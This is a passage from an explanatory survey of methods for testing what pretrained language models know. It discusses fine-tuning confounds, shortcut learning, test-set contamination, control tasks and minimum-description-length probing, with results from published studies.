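**Property conjunction** tests whether a model can find something with two properties. One item reads "What is usually located at hand and used for writing?", with the options "pen", "spoon" and "computer". Each wrong option has only one of the two properties. Many answers in this probe are longer than one token, so Talmor and colleagues could not use the hidden-word format. Instead, they paired the question with each option, and a new output head scored each pair. The head was untrained before fine-tuning, which ruled out a zero-shot test. They also trained the whole network, so this probe lacks the safeguard of frozen representations.

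RoBERTa-large reached 87%, compared with the baseline's 49%, so pretraining clearly helped. But removing the language lowered its accuracy by an average of only 4 points, and replacing words such as "and" with nonsense lowered it by 2. Talmor and colleagues think the models generally had the necessary knowledge, but they could not clearly tell whether the models could combine two properties before fine-tuning.

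They also built a version that replaced "and" with "but not", so that the right answer had the first property and lacked the second. The models reached a MAX of 79 to 96%, again with little sensitivity to language. One likely reason is that every item within a version used the same connecting words. A model could learn from the examples whether to pick the answer with both properties or only the first, without using the words "and" or "but not". It would still need facts about what pens are for, which it could have learned in pretraining.

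### Success that depends on familiar numbers

Even RoBERTa-large's ability to compare ages is narrower than its 98% score suggests. Talmor and colleagues replaced the two people's ages in the sentence with their years of birth. The model then had to reverse its answer, because a person born in 1980 is older than one born in 2000. Without fine-tuning, it was right 76% of the time.

Then the researchers kept the sentence about birth years but filled it with numbers typical of ages. Someone "born in 21" is older than someone "born in 35", yet RoBERTa-large usually answered "younger". Its accuracy fell to 12%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was consistently applying the wrong rule. It seems to have treated the numbers as ages despite the word "born". When they put years of birth into the original sentence about ages, the model answered "older" every time.

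"Born in 21" is an unusual phrase, so this failure may be partly another language mismatch. But a model that understood the sentence and could compare any two numbers would not get 88% of the items wrong. The result weakens the rule that success without fine-tuning shows a model has a skill. RoBERTa-large had learned to compare ages in sentences about ages, which the original probe could not distinguish from a more general ability.

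Talmor and colleagues also checked whether models did better on probes whose words were more common in their pretraining text. They compared RoBERTa-large with BERT-WWM and found a correlation of only 0.22 between having the better-matched vocabulary and scoring higher. Word frequencies therefore don't explain much of the difference in scores, though the check doesn't cover grammar or word order, which are much of what makes the probes unusual.

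### From failure to a perfect score

The multi-hop comparison probe builds on age comparison. An item might read "When comparing a 40, a 62 and a 51 year old, the ___ is oldest", with the options "first", "second" and "third". The model has to find the highest age and then give its position in the list. RoBERTa-large, which was very good at comparing two ages, was near chance on this probe before fine-tuning and did about as well as the baseline afterward. BERT-WWM reached 65%, but only as the number of examples approached 4,000, and the language made little difference to its accuracy.

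Lialin and colleagues (2022) gave the oLMpics probes to 29 models, including T5, BART and ALBERT. Most scored close to 34% zero-shot on multi-hop comparison, where guessing would give 33%. Their paper, *Life after BERT*, suggested that existing pretraining methods do not teach the skill. They then fine-tuned nine of the models, and most became nearly perfect. RoBERTa-large, BART-large and T5-large all reached 100%, while DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 59%.

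A jump from chance to 100% could mean that the models needed practice only with the strange sentence, or that they learned from the examples to match the position of the largest number with one of three words. Lialin and colleagues report neither a no-language control nor a baseline without pretraining, so their scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The earlier oLMpics results favour the explanation that RoBERTa-large learned the task during fine-tuning. The model had a MAX of 49% on the same probe when Talmor and colleagues trained only its output head. If its representations had already contained the answer in an accessible form, training the head should have been enough to extract it. Lialin and colleagues do not state whether they froze the main network. If they trained all of it, that could explain why the same model went from 49% to 100%.

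The perfect scores are still useful evidence. DistilBERT scored 59%, so the task was not trivial for every pretrained model, and pretraining may have given the larger models a better starting point for learning it. But they could have had that advantage without already having the ability, so the fine-tuned scores don't contradict the claim that pretraining had failed to teach it.

### Inoculation and its critics

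*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) applies a similar method to challenge datasets, which researchers make by altering the items of an existing benchmark until models do badly. A model may score low on a challenge dataset because it cannot handle the altered items, or only because its original training data contained nothing like them.

Most of the challenge datasets they studied concern natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One dataset adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence. The right answer stays the same, but models that associate "not" with contradiction often get it wrong.

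Liu and colleagues took models that had trained on the original benchmark and fine-tuned them on a small number of challenge examples. They then tested the models on new items from both datasets. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could easily learn what was missing.
- Neither score changes. The challenge has exposed a weakness in the model that a little training does not fix.
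- The score on the original test falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets pull the model in different directions, perhaps because one has a different mix of answers or contains a shortcut that fails in the other.

All three outcomes occurred. Fine-tuning a model called ESIM on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap on the dataset with the added "not". Fine-tuning hardly helped on misspelled sentences, even for a version of ESIM that could read individual characters.

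Fine-tuning on 100 numerical reasoning examples closed the whole gap for ESIM but lowered its score on the original test. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut it could have used. They found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80%. For example, 35% of the items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral".

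The score on the original test is a useful addition to the oLMpics protocol, because a drop in that score can show that a model has learned a habit specific to the new data.

Another example is Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. Fine-tuning a model on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but made it worse on ordinary passages, probably because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) examines this possible overfitting and proposes changes to the method for question answering.

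Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues argue in *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) that even good scores on both tests are inconclusive, because the model may have learned quirks that the new challenge items share with the fine-tuning examples.

One experiment fine-tuned BERT on sentences about quantities, where, for example, "lasted more than 7 years" implies "lasted more than 2 years". After about 10,000 examples, BERT did well on new sentences of this kind. Under the rules of inoculation, this result means that the original training data lacked such sentences, not that the model itself had a weakness.

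Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT using only numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, keeping the same sentence templates. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They suggest BERT had mostly memorized how particular pairs of numbers compare, which contradicts the conclusion from the standard method.

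The same kind of check gave a better result for pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT could generalize to verbs that were absent from the fine-tuning examples, but had more difficulty generalizing from simple sentences to complex ones. How well a fine-tuned ability generalizes therefore depends on how the test items differ from the training items, and a random split of one dataset may leave out the differences that matter.

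### Facts that fine-tuning cannot reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, show that a model can still fail a test after fine-tuning even if it has learned what the test requires. They created 100,000 imaginary people and used a computer program to write a six-sentence biography of each. The biographies gave a person's date and city of birth, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, always in the same order.

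They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch only on these biographies, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. It learned to predict the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who were not covered by the fine-tuning questions.

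With full fine-tuning, the model learned the training questions almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the test questions was 9.7%. A larger model, more passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li then pretrained the model on five biographies of each person that differed in wording and sentence order. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy on the test questions was 96.6%. Only the variety of the pretraining text had changed, not the facts or the questions.

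To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's representations at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer just 2% of the time until the token immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the earlier details together, such as the date of birth and the university, rather than to the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the model could not use it to recall the employer.

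After the model was trained on varied biographies, a classifier could identify nearly all six facts before the biography had mentioned any of them. The model had linked each fact directly to the name. This link also explains why dates of birth, which always came straight after the name, were the easiest facts to recover in the original experiment, at 33%.

The first model would have produced almost all the facts if a tester had given it the opening of a biography and asked for the next fact, but very few if the tester had fine-tuned it on questions. Whether the model "knew" the facts depends on whether knowledge means being able to continue a familiar passage or being able to answer from the name alone. The low score after fine-tuning correctly measured the second ability, but it was not evidence that the model lacked the facts.

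The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining itself, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. They compare this to a student who studies to pass the test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

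Models similar to BERT had more difficulty. Even with varied biographies, they could not answer the questions after fine-tuning unless the answer was a single word or a set of independent words, such as a month, day and year. Most oLMpics probes have one-word answers, so they largely avoid this limitation.

Ordinary pretraining text is more varied than a set of identical biographies, especially when it is about famous people. The risk of missing a fact should therefore be greatest for people and things that the text mentions rarely or always in the same way. Even then, varied text about other people can help. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model also became much better at answering questions about those who had just one biography.

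## What a model learns from the fine-tuning data itself

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score because the model memorizes answers or learns that a certain word usually goes with a certain label. In both cases the model is overfitting, or adapting to details of its training data that don't hold for the task in general. How serious the problem is depends on how much the training data has in common with the test.

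### Memorized answers

A program that stored every test item with its answer could score 100% on a benchmark and be useless on any other question. A model's score after training on the test items therefore doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 2 chat model on the items it would be tested on, and another copy on a different split of the same benchmark. On MNLI, a test of natural language inference, the copy that had seen the test items scored 99.7% and the other 72.0%. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical problems, the scores were 100% and 74.3%. Memorization was less complete on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, where the copy trained on the test items scored only 54.0%.

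The researchers then paraphrased the test items. The copy that had memorized the originals fell to 73.7% on MNLI and 78.7% on PIQA, so most of its advantage had depended on exact wording. But some paraphrases may have been harder than the originals or had a different correct answer. On RTE, another inference test, this copy scored 67.9% on the paraphrases, while the copy that had never seen the test items scored 80.5% on the originals. The researchers used the same GPT-3 model to write the paraphrases and check their meaning, so the check may have missed some errors.

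### Patterns that both splits share

A model fine-tuned on a benchmark's training split can't answer the test items just by looking up memorized answers, but both splits usually contain the same accidental patterns. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference. The makers of one dataset paid people to write a sentence contradicting a given sentence. An easy way to contradict "the man is sleeping" is to add "not". People are much less likely to use "not" when writing a sentence that follows from the given one. A model can therefore learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", and because the split is random, this works about equally well on the test items.

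Suppose a test has 1,000 items and three possible labels, and that 200 items contain "not", of which 160 are contradictions. A model that answers "contradiction" for those 200 and guesses on the rest will get about 160 + 267 items right, or 43%, without comparing any two sentences. Guessing on every item would get 33%. The model would also wrongly label "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping" as a contradiction.

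Linzen describes a similar failure in a version of BERT that scored well on MNLI's own test items. The model tended to treat "the detective followed the suspect" as implying "the suspect followed the detective." Other researchers had found that adding training examples in which word order mattered made BERT more sensitive to it. This suggests that BERT could learn to use word order, but the original fine-tuning data rarely required it.

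Linzen objects to the practice of pretraining a model on any amount of text, fine-tuning it on a benchmark's training split and ranking it by its score on the test split. This rewards models for capturing the patterns of one dataset, even those a person wouldn't consider part of the task. The ranking also doesn't account for how much text each model needed. By his estimate, BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and the later model T5 from about 130 billion, while a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million before adulthood. T5 scored over 20 points higher than BERT on a popular set of benchmarks, although the two differed mainly in scale.

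He proposes that researchers use some benchmarks only for testing, with items that experts design so that simple shortcuts fail. But he concedes that a pretrained model must still be taught the task, and suggests using a separate dataset for this. His proposal therefore keeps fine-tuning, but changes the source of the data and favours models that need little of it.

Testing on data from the same source as the fine-tuning data makes more sense when the aim is to predict how well a model will do a particular job. A company that wants to sort its customers' emails may be happy for the model to learn the quirks of those emails. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, draw this distinction between tests that imitate a model's intended use and tests that diagnose a particular ability.

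The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other properties from the representations of 25 models. The accuracies of just three classifiers predicted the models' fine-tuned benchmark scores with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of predictions from random numbers. This suggests that fine-tuned scores partly reflect what a model's representations contained before fine-tuning. However, 20 of the 25 models were deliberately damaged copies of other models in the study, so the relationship may exist partly because the damage lowered both classifier accuracies and benchmark scores.

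### Reinforcement learning on the test set

If a model learns things from a benchmark's training split that help only on that benchmark, we might expect it to do even better after training on the test items themselves. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between training on the two sets with reinforcement learning. Here, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the correct final answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely.

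The researchers trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another on its test split, and then tested both on the test split. They call the copy trained on the test items an oracle, and define the Oracle Performance Gap as:

gap = (oracle's score − score of the copy trained on the training split) / oracle's score

If the oracle scores 80% and the other copy scores 60%, the gap is 20/80, or 25%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions. MATH and DeepScaler contain competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

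| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

Training on the test items gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test splits are so similar that keeping the test items unseen no longer makes these benchmarks a good test of generalization.

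However, the oracle still got 26% of the MATH test problems wrong after training on them, so it had not memorized every answer. This is probably because reinforcement learning of this kind never shows the model a correct solution. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and if all five were wrong, the rewards contained no information about the right answer. The small gap may therefore reflect the training method more than the benchmark.

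The results for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, support this explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same benchmarks, but on MATH a copy trained on worked solutions from the training split scored 42.0%, which is 34.6% below the oracle's 64.2%. If similarity between the splits were enough to remove the gap, the gap should have been small here too. A weakness of this comparison is that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, with both scores below the 68.8% it achieved before fine-tuning.

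Reinforcement learning may also have improved habits that help on any problem of the same kind, such as checking a calculation or giving the final answer in the expected place. Training on a tenth of the MATH training problems raised the score to 73.6%, nearly as high as training on all of them. On GSM8K, though, training on a tenth of the problems gave almost no improvement. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more extreme claim, that a single example can work as well as an entire dataset, and links such conflicting findings to how well the model already suits the task.

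Another possibility is that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems in pretraining, which would have helped both copies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, warn that contamination can make the results of reinforcement learning unreliable. Chen and colleagues reply that training improved on the original scores, but a model that remembered some of the problems could still have improved on others. Their results for Llama 3 are better evidence, because its gap was at most 1.1% on the three mathematics benchmarks. Contamination specific to Qwen2.5 is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

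A gap near zero also doesn't show whether the model learned a general ability or a shortcut, since both copies could have learned the same shortcut. To look for narrow learning, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 very similar mathematics problems and tested it on sets of problems increasingly different from those. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two problems, but the gain clearly shrank as the problems became less similar.

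The researchers also rewrote problems to include an unfamiliar rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, often because it kept using the normal rule. But they don't report the model's score on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so this habit may have come from pretraining.

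### Sentences that come in pairs

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang et al., 2021) looked for shortcuts in Winograd schemas, which are tests of common sense. One item is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The model has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

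The original Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 items written by experts. WinoGrande, a later collection written by paid online workers, has about 41,000 training items. Models trained on WinoGrande were approaching human scores, and Elazar and colleagues wanted to know how much of this success came from common sense learned in pretraining.

The researchers first gave credit only if a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. A model that always chooses the trophy gets one sentence in each pair right, so it scores 50% on single sentences but 0% on pairs. Random guessing scores 50% on single sentences and 25% on pairs.

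They also removed information needed to solve the item. In one version, they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another, they kept only "because it is too large". The table shows the scores of RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on WinoGrande.

| Text given to the model | Original challenge, single | Original challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
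|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.71% | 79.41% | 71.49% | 58.45% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.72% | 40.35% | 53.07% | 31.05% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.88% | 33.88% | 53.11% | 22.34% |

Scoring by pairs lowered the results by 10 to 13 points, although some drop is expected because a pair is harder to get right by chance. The scores on the incomplete sentences are more revealing. The model solved 40% of pairs in the original challenge without being told what the candidates were, so it must have been using clues other than the intended reasoning. WinoGrande had fewer such clues. The model may also have remembered some items from the original challenge, since the trophy sentence appears on many web pages.

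To test models without fine-tuning, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct answer and hid the word that differs between the two sentences. The model had to complete "because the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small", and do the same for the suitcase. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large got 54.86% of the single items right but only 12.50% of the pairs. Even the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 20.83% of the pairs, which is below chance.

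They take this as evidence that the models had learned very little of the necessary common sense in pretraining. But a strong preference for one answer word, like the preference for "larger" in the mouse example, could have hidden some of a model's knowledge, and the test did not correct for such preferences. Both items in a pair offer the same two words, with a different one correct each time, so a model that gets exactly one right must have chosen the same word twice. RoBERTa-large's two scores imply that it did this for about 85% of the pairs.

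Odd wording may also have lowered the zero-shot scores. In one WinoGrande item, someone buys a steel property and a wooden property, and the model has to say which "was harder". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are unnatural and that fine-tuning may have helped models adapt to them.

They checked whether their new format was harder than the original. After fine-tuning on each format, RoBERTa-large scored 70.06% on the new one and 66.10% on the old. But fine-tuning can remove the effects of an unfamiliar format, so these scores don't show how hard the new format was for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

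When the researchers fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande data, most improved slowly. They argue that no training set could supply common sense in general, because there are too many facts to cover. The item about properties might teach a model that steel is hard, which would help it answer a question about a steel ball, but the model would learn nothing about styrofoam.

ALBERT was an exception and improved suddenly at 500 examples. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may already have stored some of the facts and learned from the examples how to reason with them, but they leave the question open.

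The incomplete sentences are good evidence that ordinary scores on the original challenge were too high. The evidence that pretraining had taught the models almost no common sense is weaker, because an unfamiliar format and a preference for certain words could also have caused the low zero-shot scores.

### Task examples in earlier training

A zero-shot score may reflect earlier training on the task. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) define task contamination as the presence of a task's training examples in a model's pretraining data, and they apply the same idea to the data used to tune a model to follow instructions. A model trained on such examples is no longer new to the task, even if it has never seen the test items.

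One study searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on the base model LLaMA, for examples of 16 tasks. Where a model's data contained between 4 and 33 examples of a task, the model scored 7.2% to 14.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of SST-2, which asks whether a film review is favourable, and its score rose by 14.6%. Vicuna's data contained none, and its score fell by 1.0%. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, Vicuna had 28 examples and improved by 10.0%, while Alpaca had none and fell by 0.4%.

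This pattern suggests that a few examples can make a large difference, but there were only five such cases. Scores also changed greatly on some tasks where the search found no examples. Alpaca improved by 24.2% on one, and Vicuna fell by 23.2% on another. The search could also have missed examples in an unexpected format. We also can't tell what the examples taught, though eight film reviews could much more easily teach a model which label to write than what praise looks like.

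Li and Flanigan also compared 12 models on datasets from before and after the collection of each model's training data. The models were much more likely on the older datasets to beat the simple rule of always giving the most common answer. Models beat this rule by a statistically significant margin in only one of 51 combinations of model and newer dataset with no sign of contamination. The newer datasets were not harder for fine-tuned models, so difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference.

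The 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, and many were weak by current standards, so their failures on new tasks are not evidence that recent models would fail too. Li and Flanigan also say they could not determine how much of the improvement on older datasets came from contamination.

### Comparing real labels with random ones

Researchers can test how much a classifier can learn from its own training examples by giving it labels that no earlier training could have taught. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applies this method to classifiers that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Such a classifier might succeed because ELMo represents "walk" as a verb in a given sentence, or because the classifier recognizes the word and has learned from its training examples that it is usually a verb.

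Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving every distinct word a random label from the 45 parts of speech. If "walk" received the label "adverb", it kept that label everywhere in the training and test data. The only way to predict these labels is to identify each word and remember its label. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy with the real labels − accuracy with the random labels

They compared linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, with small neural networks that have a hidden layer between input and output.

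| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three classifiers were about equally accurate with the real labels. But the network with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well with random labels, so it could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing words. The linear classifier's accuracy is better evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form.

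Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity for parts of speech, because the classifier needed fewer examples to learn the real task than to memorize random labels. This supports using small training sets, as in oLMpics. But when the classifiers predicted grammatical links between words, training on less data also greatly reduced their accuracy on the real task.

A tester could apply the same method to a whole model by fine-tuning one copy on real labels and another on random ones. The result would be informative only if the randomly labeled items appeared in both the training and test data. In the oLMpics size probe, for example, the training data has pairs of animals and the test has pairs of other objects, so learning random labels for the animal pairs would not help the model predict random labels for the others. Accuracy on the control would stay near 50% however much the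 model had memorized, so high selectivity would mean little.

Selectivity also fails to detect many shortcuts. Random labels break the link between "not" and the label "contradiction", as well as the link between the labels and the real relationship between the sentences. A model that relied entirely on "not" would do well with the real labels and badly with random ones, so it would look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong unless the researcher has also ruled out such shortcuts.

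One solution is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes classifiers that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Early states helped more often, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing how early a state came. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which preserved the advantage of early states but removed any other pattern. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they had learned something besides position.

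Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to how Hewitt and Liang constructed their random labels. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence. In the control task, it always has the same random label, so context is irrelevant and the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. The real and random tasks therefore differ in more than whether pretraining could have helped. A classifier might have trouble with random labels because it is bad at memorizing words, even if it is very good at learning grammatical rules from its training examples.

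*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success with random labels comes only from the classifier. The researchers tested a method that prompts a language model for parts of speech. Its accuracy was 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points lower than on the real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. A pretrained model may make random labels easier to learn because its representations clearly identify each word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a high score, but it doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

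### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

Selectivity compares accuracies after training, which can hide large differences in how much a model had to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this amount by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the items.

The number of bits depends on how well a model predicts the labels. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a label with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a label with a probability of 1/4 takes two. Good predictions make the message short, while a confident mistake lengthens it considerably. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, that label takes 6.6 bits.

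The online version of the method divides the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block without using a model, at the cost of a random guess. Sender and receiver then train identical models on that block, and the sender uses the model's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given the items in that block)

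Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability according to the model trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs from i = 1 to the second-to-last block.

Suppose there are 16 size comparisons, each with two possible answers, divided into blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The table shows two models across these blocks, assuming for simplicity that each model gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

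| Items to send | Items already used for training | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | None | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 5–8 | 1–4 | Probability 0.8, 1.3 bits | Probability 0.5, 4.0 bits |
| 9–16 | 1–8 | Probability 0.9, 1.2 bits | Probability 0.7, 4.1 bits |
| Total | | 6.5 bits | 12.1 bits |

Sending all the labels without a model would take 16 bits. The fast learner saves more than half of that, while the slow learner saves about a quarter. After training on all 16 items, both might have the same accuracy. Like the weighted average in oLMpics, the total favors models that learn early, but it also depends on how confident the model is in each answer.

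Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random labels. They used a classifier with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
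| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

For layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. For layer 0, the classifier is more accurate with random labels, yet the real ones take far fewer bits. The classifier could learn both sets of labels, but the real ones were much easier. Voita and Titov also report that code length changed little across ten classifier designs, while the conclusions drawn from accuracy depended on the design.

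Code length measures how easily a model learns the labels in a dataset, but not why they are easy to learn. As with the learning curves in oLMpics, a good result could mean that the model already had the ability or that the task is easy to learn from scratch. A tester can check for the second possibility by measuring the code length again with an untrained model of the same design. If the untrained model needs far more bits, pretraining must have helped, although it may have given the model a better starting point for learning rather than the ability itself.

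A shortcut can also produce a short code. If "not" nearly always appears with the label "contradiction", a model will quickly learn this, so many labels will take few bits to encode and the model will score well on both splits. To detect the shortcut, a tester needs items that contain "not" but have a different label.

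## How the choice of data and training recipe biases the result

A fine-tuned score can mislead even when no test item has leaked into the training data and the model has learned no shortcut. Leaving chance aside, the score depends on:

- the ability the model had before fine-tuning
- the content of the fine-tuning data
- the training recipe, which includes the number of passes through the data, the size of each update and the choice of parameters to update
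- how readily the model changes under that recipe

A test of what a model learned in pretraining should measure only the ability it had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every model on the same data with the same recipe doesn't isolate that ability, because one model may learn more than another from the same examples.

### Two models with the same training

Suppose a tester gives two models a biology test with lettered options, fine-tunes both on the same biology questions in the same format, and tests them again.

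| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| B | 50% | 72% | 22 |

B trailed A by ten points and now leads by two, and the four scores fit two explanations equally well. B may have known more biology than A all along and lost marks because it was bad at matching answers to letters. The later scores would then be the fairer comparison. Or B may have known less biology and learned more of it from the training questions, which would make the earlier scores a better guide to what the models knew.

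The tester could help settle whether format or content explains the gain by fine-tuning fresh copies of both models on questions about the rules of football, with the same layout and number of options. If B then scores 69% on the biology test, it has gained 19 of its 22 points without any fine-tuning on biology, so its earlier low score was probably due to the format. If it scores only 52%, most of the original gain probably came from the content of the biology questions.

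A small gain from the football questions would be weaker evidence than a large one, because B might not have learned the format properly, or might have forgotten some biology while learning it. The tester could check the first possibility with new football questions. The two kinds of gain also don't simply add up, since a model that can't use the letters can't show what it has learned about biology.

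In an experiment close to this one, Li and Wagle (2026, *LLM-as-Jev*) fine-tuned two Qwen models to choose from a numbered list of options. One training set contained only questions about intent, in which the model decides what a person making a request wants. Li and Wagle then tested the models in the same format on MMLU and on Banking77, a set of requests to a bank sorted into 77 categories.

| Model | Banking77 before | Banking77 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
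|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 69.0% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.2% | 64.0% | 46.8% | 45.2% |

If unfamiliarity with numbered options had been lowering the MMLU scores, practice with that format should have raised them. Both scores fell, so either the format was not much of a problem on MMLU or the training did enough harm to hide the benefit.

The smaller model's gain of 41.8 points on Banking77 could have more than one cause. Li and Wagle write that fine-tuning teaches small models to comply with the format. But their scoring method compares only the probabilities of the listed options, so the model could not have lost marks by writing an invalid answer. It may have learned to choose from a very long list, or which requests belong in which category. Training it on lists of 77 options about an unrelated subject would help to distinguish between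 these two explanations.

### The source of the data

Different training data can move the same model's score in opposite directions. The larger model lost 4.0 points on MMLU when Li and Wagle trained it only on intent data, but gained 0.8 when they mixed in reasoning questions. The model trained only on intent data also answered "yes" too often on another benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. The mixed data was used for fewer than a third as many training steps, so the differences may not be due to content alone.

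Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. A tester might reasonably use any of the four to prepare a model for a mathematics test. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. It also varied substantially on two other sets of competition problems.

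The starting model was the same every time, so its prior ability can't explain the spread. A tester who had tried only one dataset couldn't have known whether the score was near the top or the bottom of that range. Using one dataset for every model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the dataset might suit some models better than others.

The length of the training solutions may explain some of the difference. In their main experiments, Wang and Heckel limited each response to 3,072 tokens. If they applied the same limit here, a model that had learned to write long solutions would sometimes have reached it before giving its final answer. They also don't describe any repeated runs on the same dataset, so part of the spread may be due to chance.

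A benchmark's own training data isn't always available or a good match for the test. Many reasoning benchmarks have no training split, and Wang and Heckel point out that the data supplied with MMLU is mostly reading comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge.

### Chance differences between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce different scores because training involves random choices. These usually include the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. A number called the seed determines these choices.

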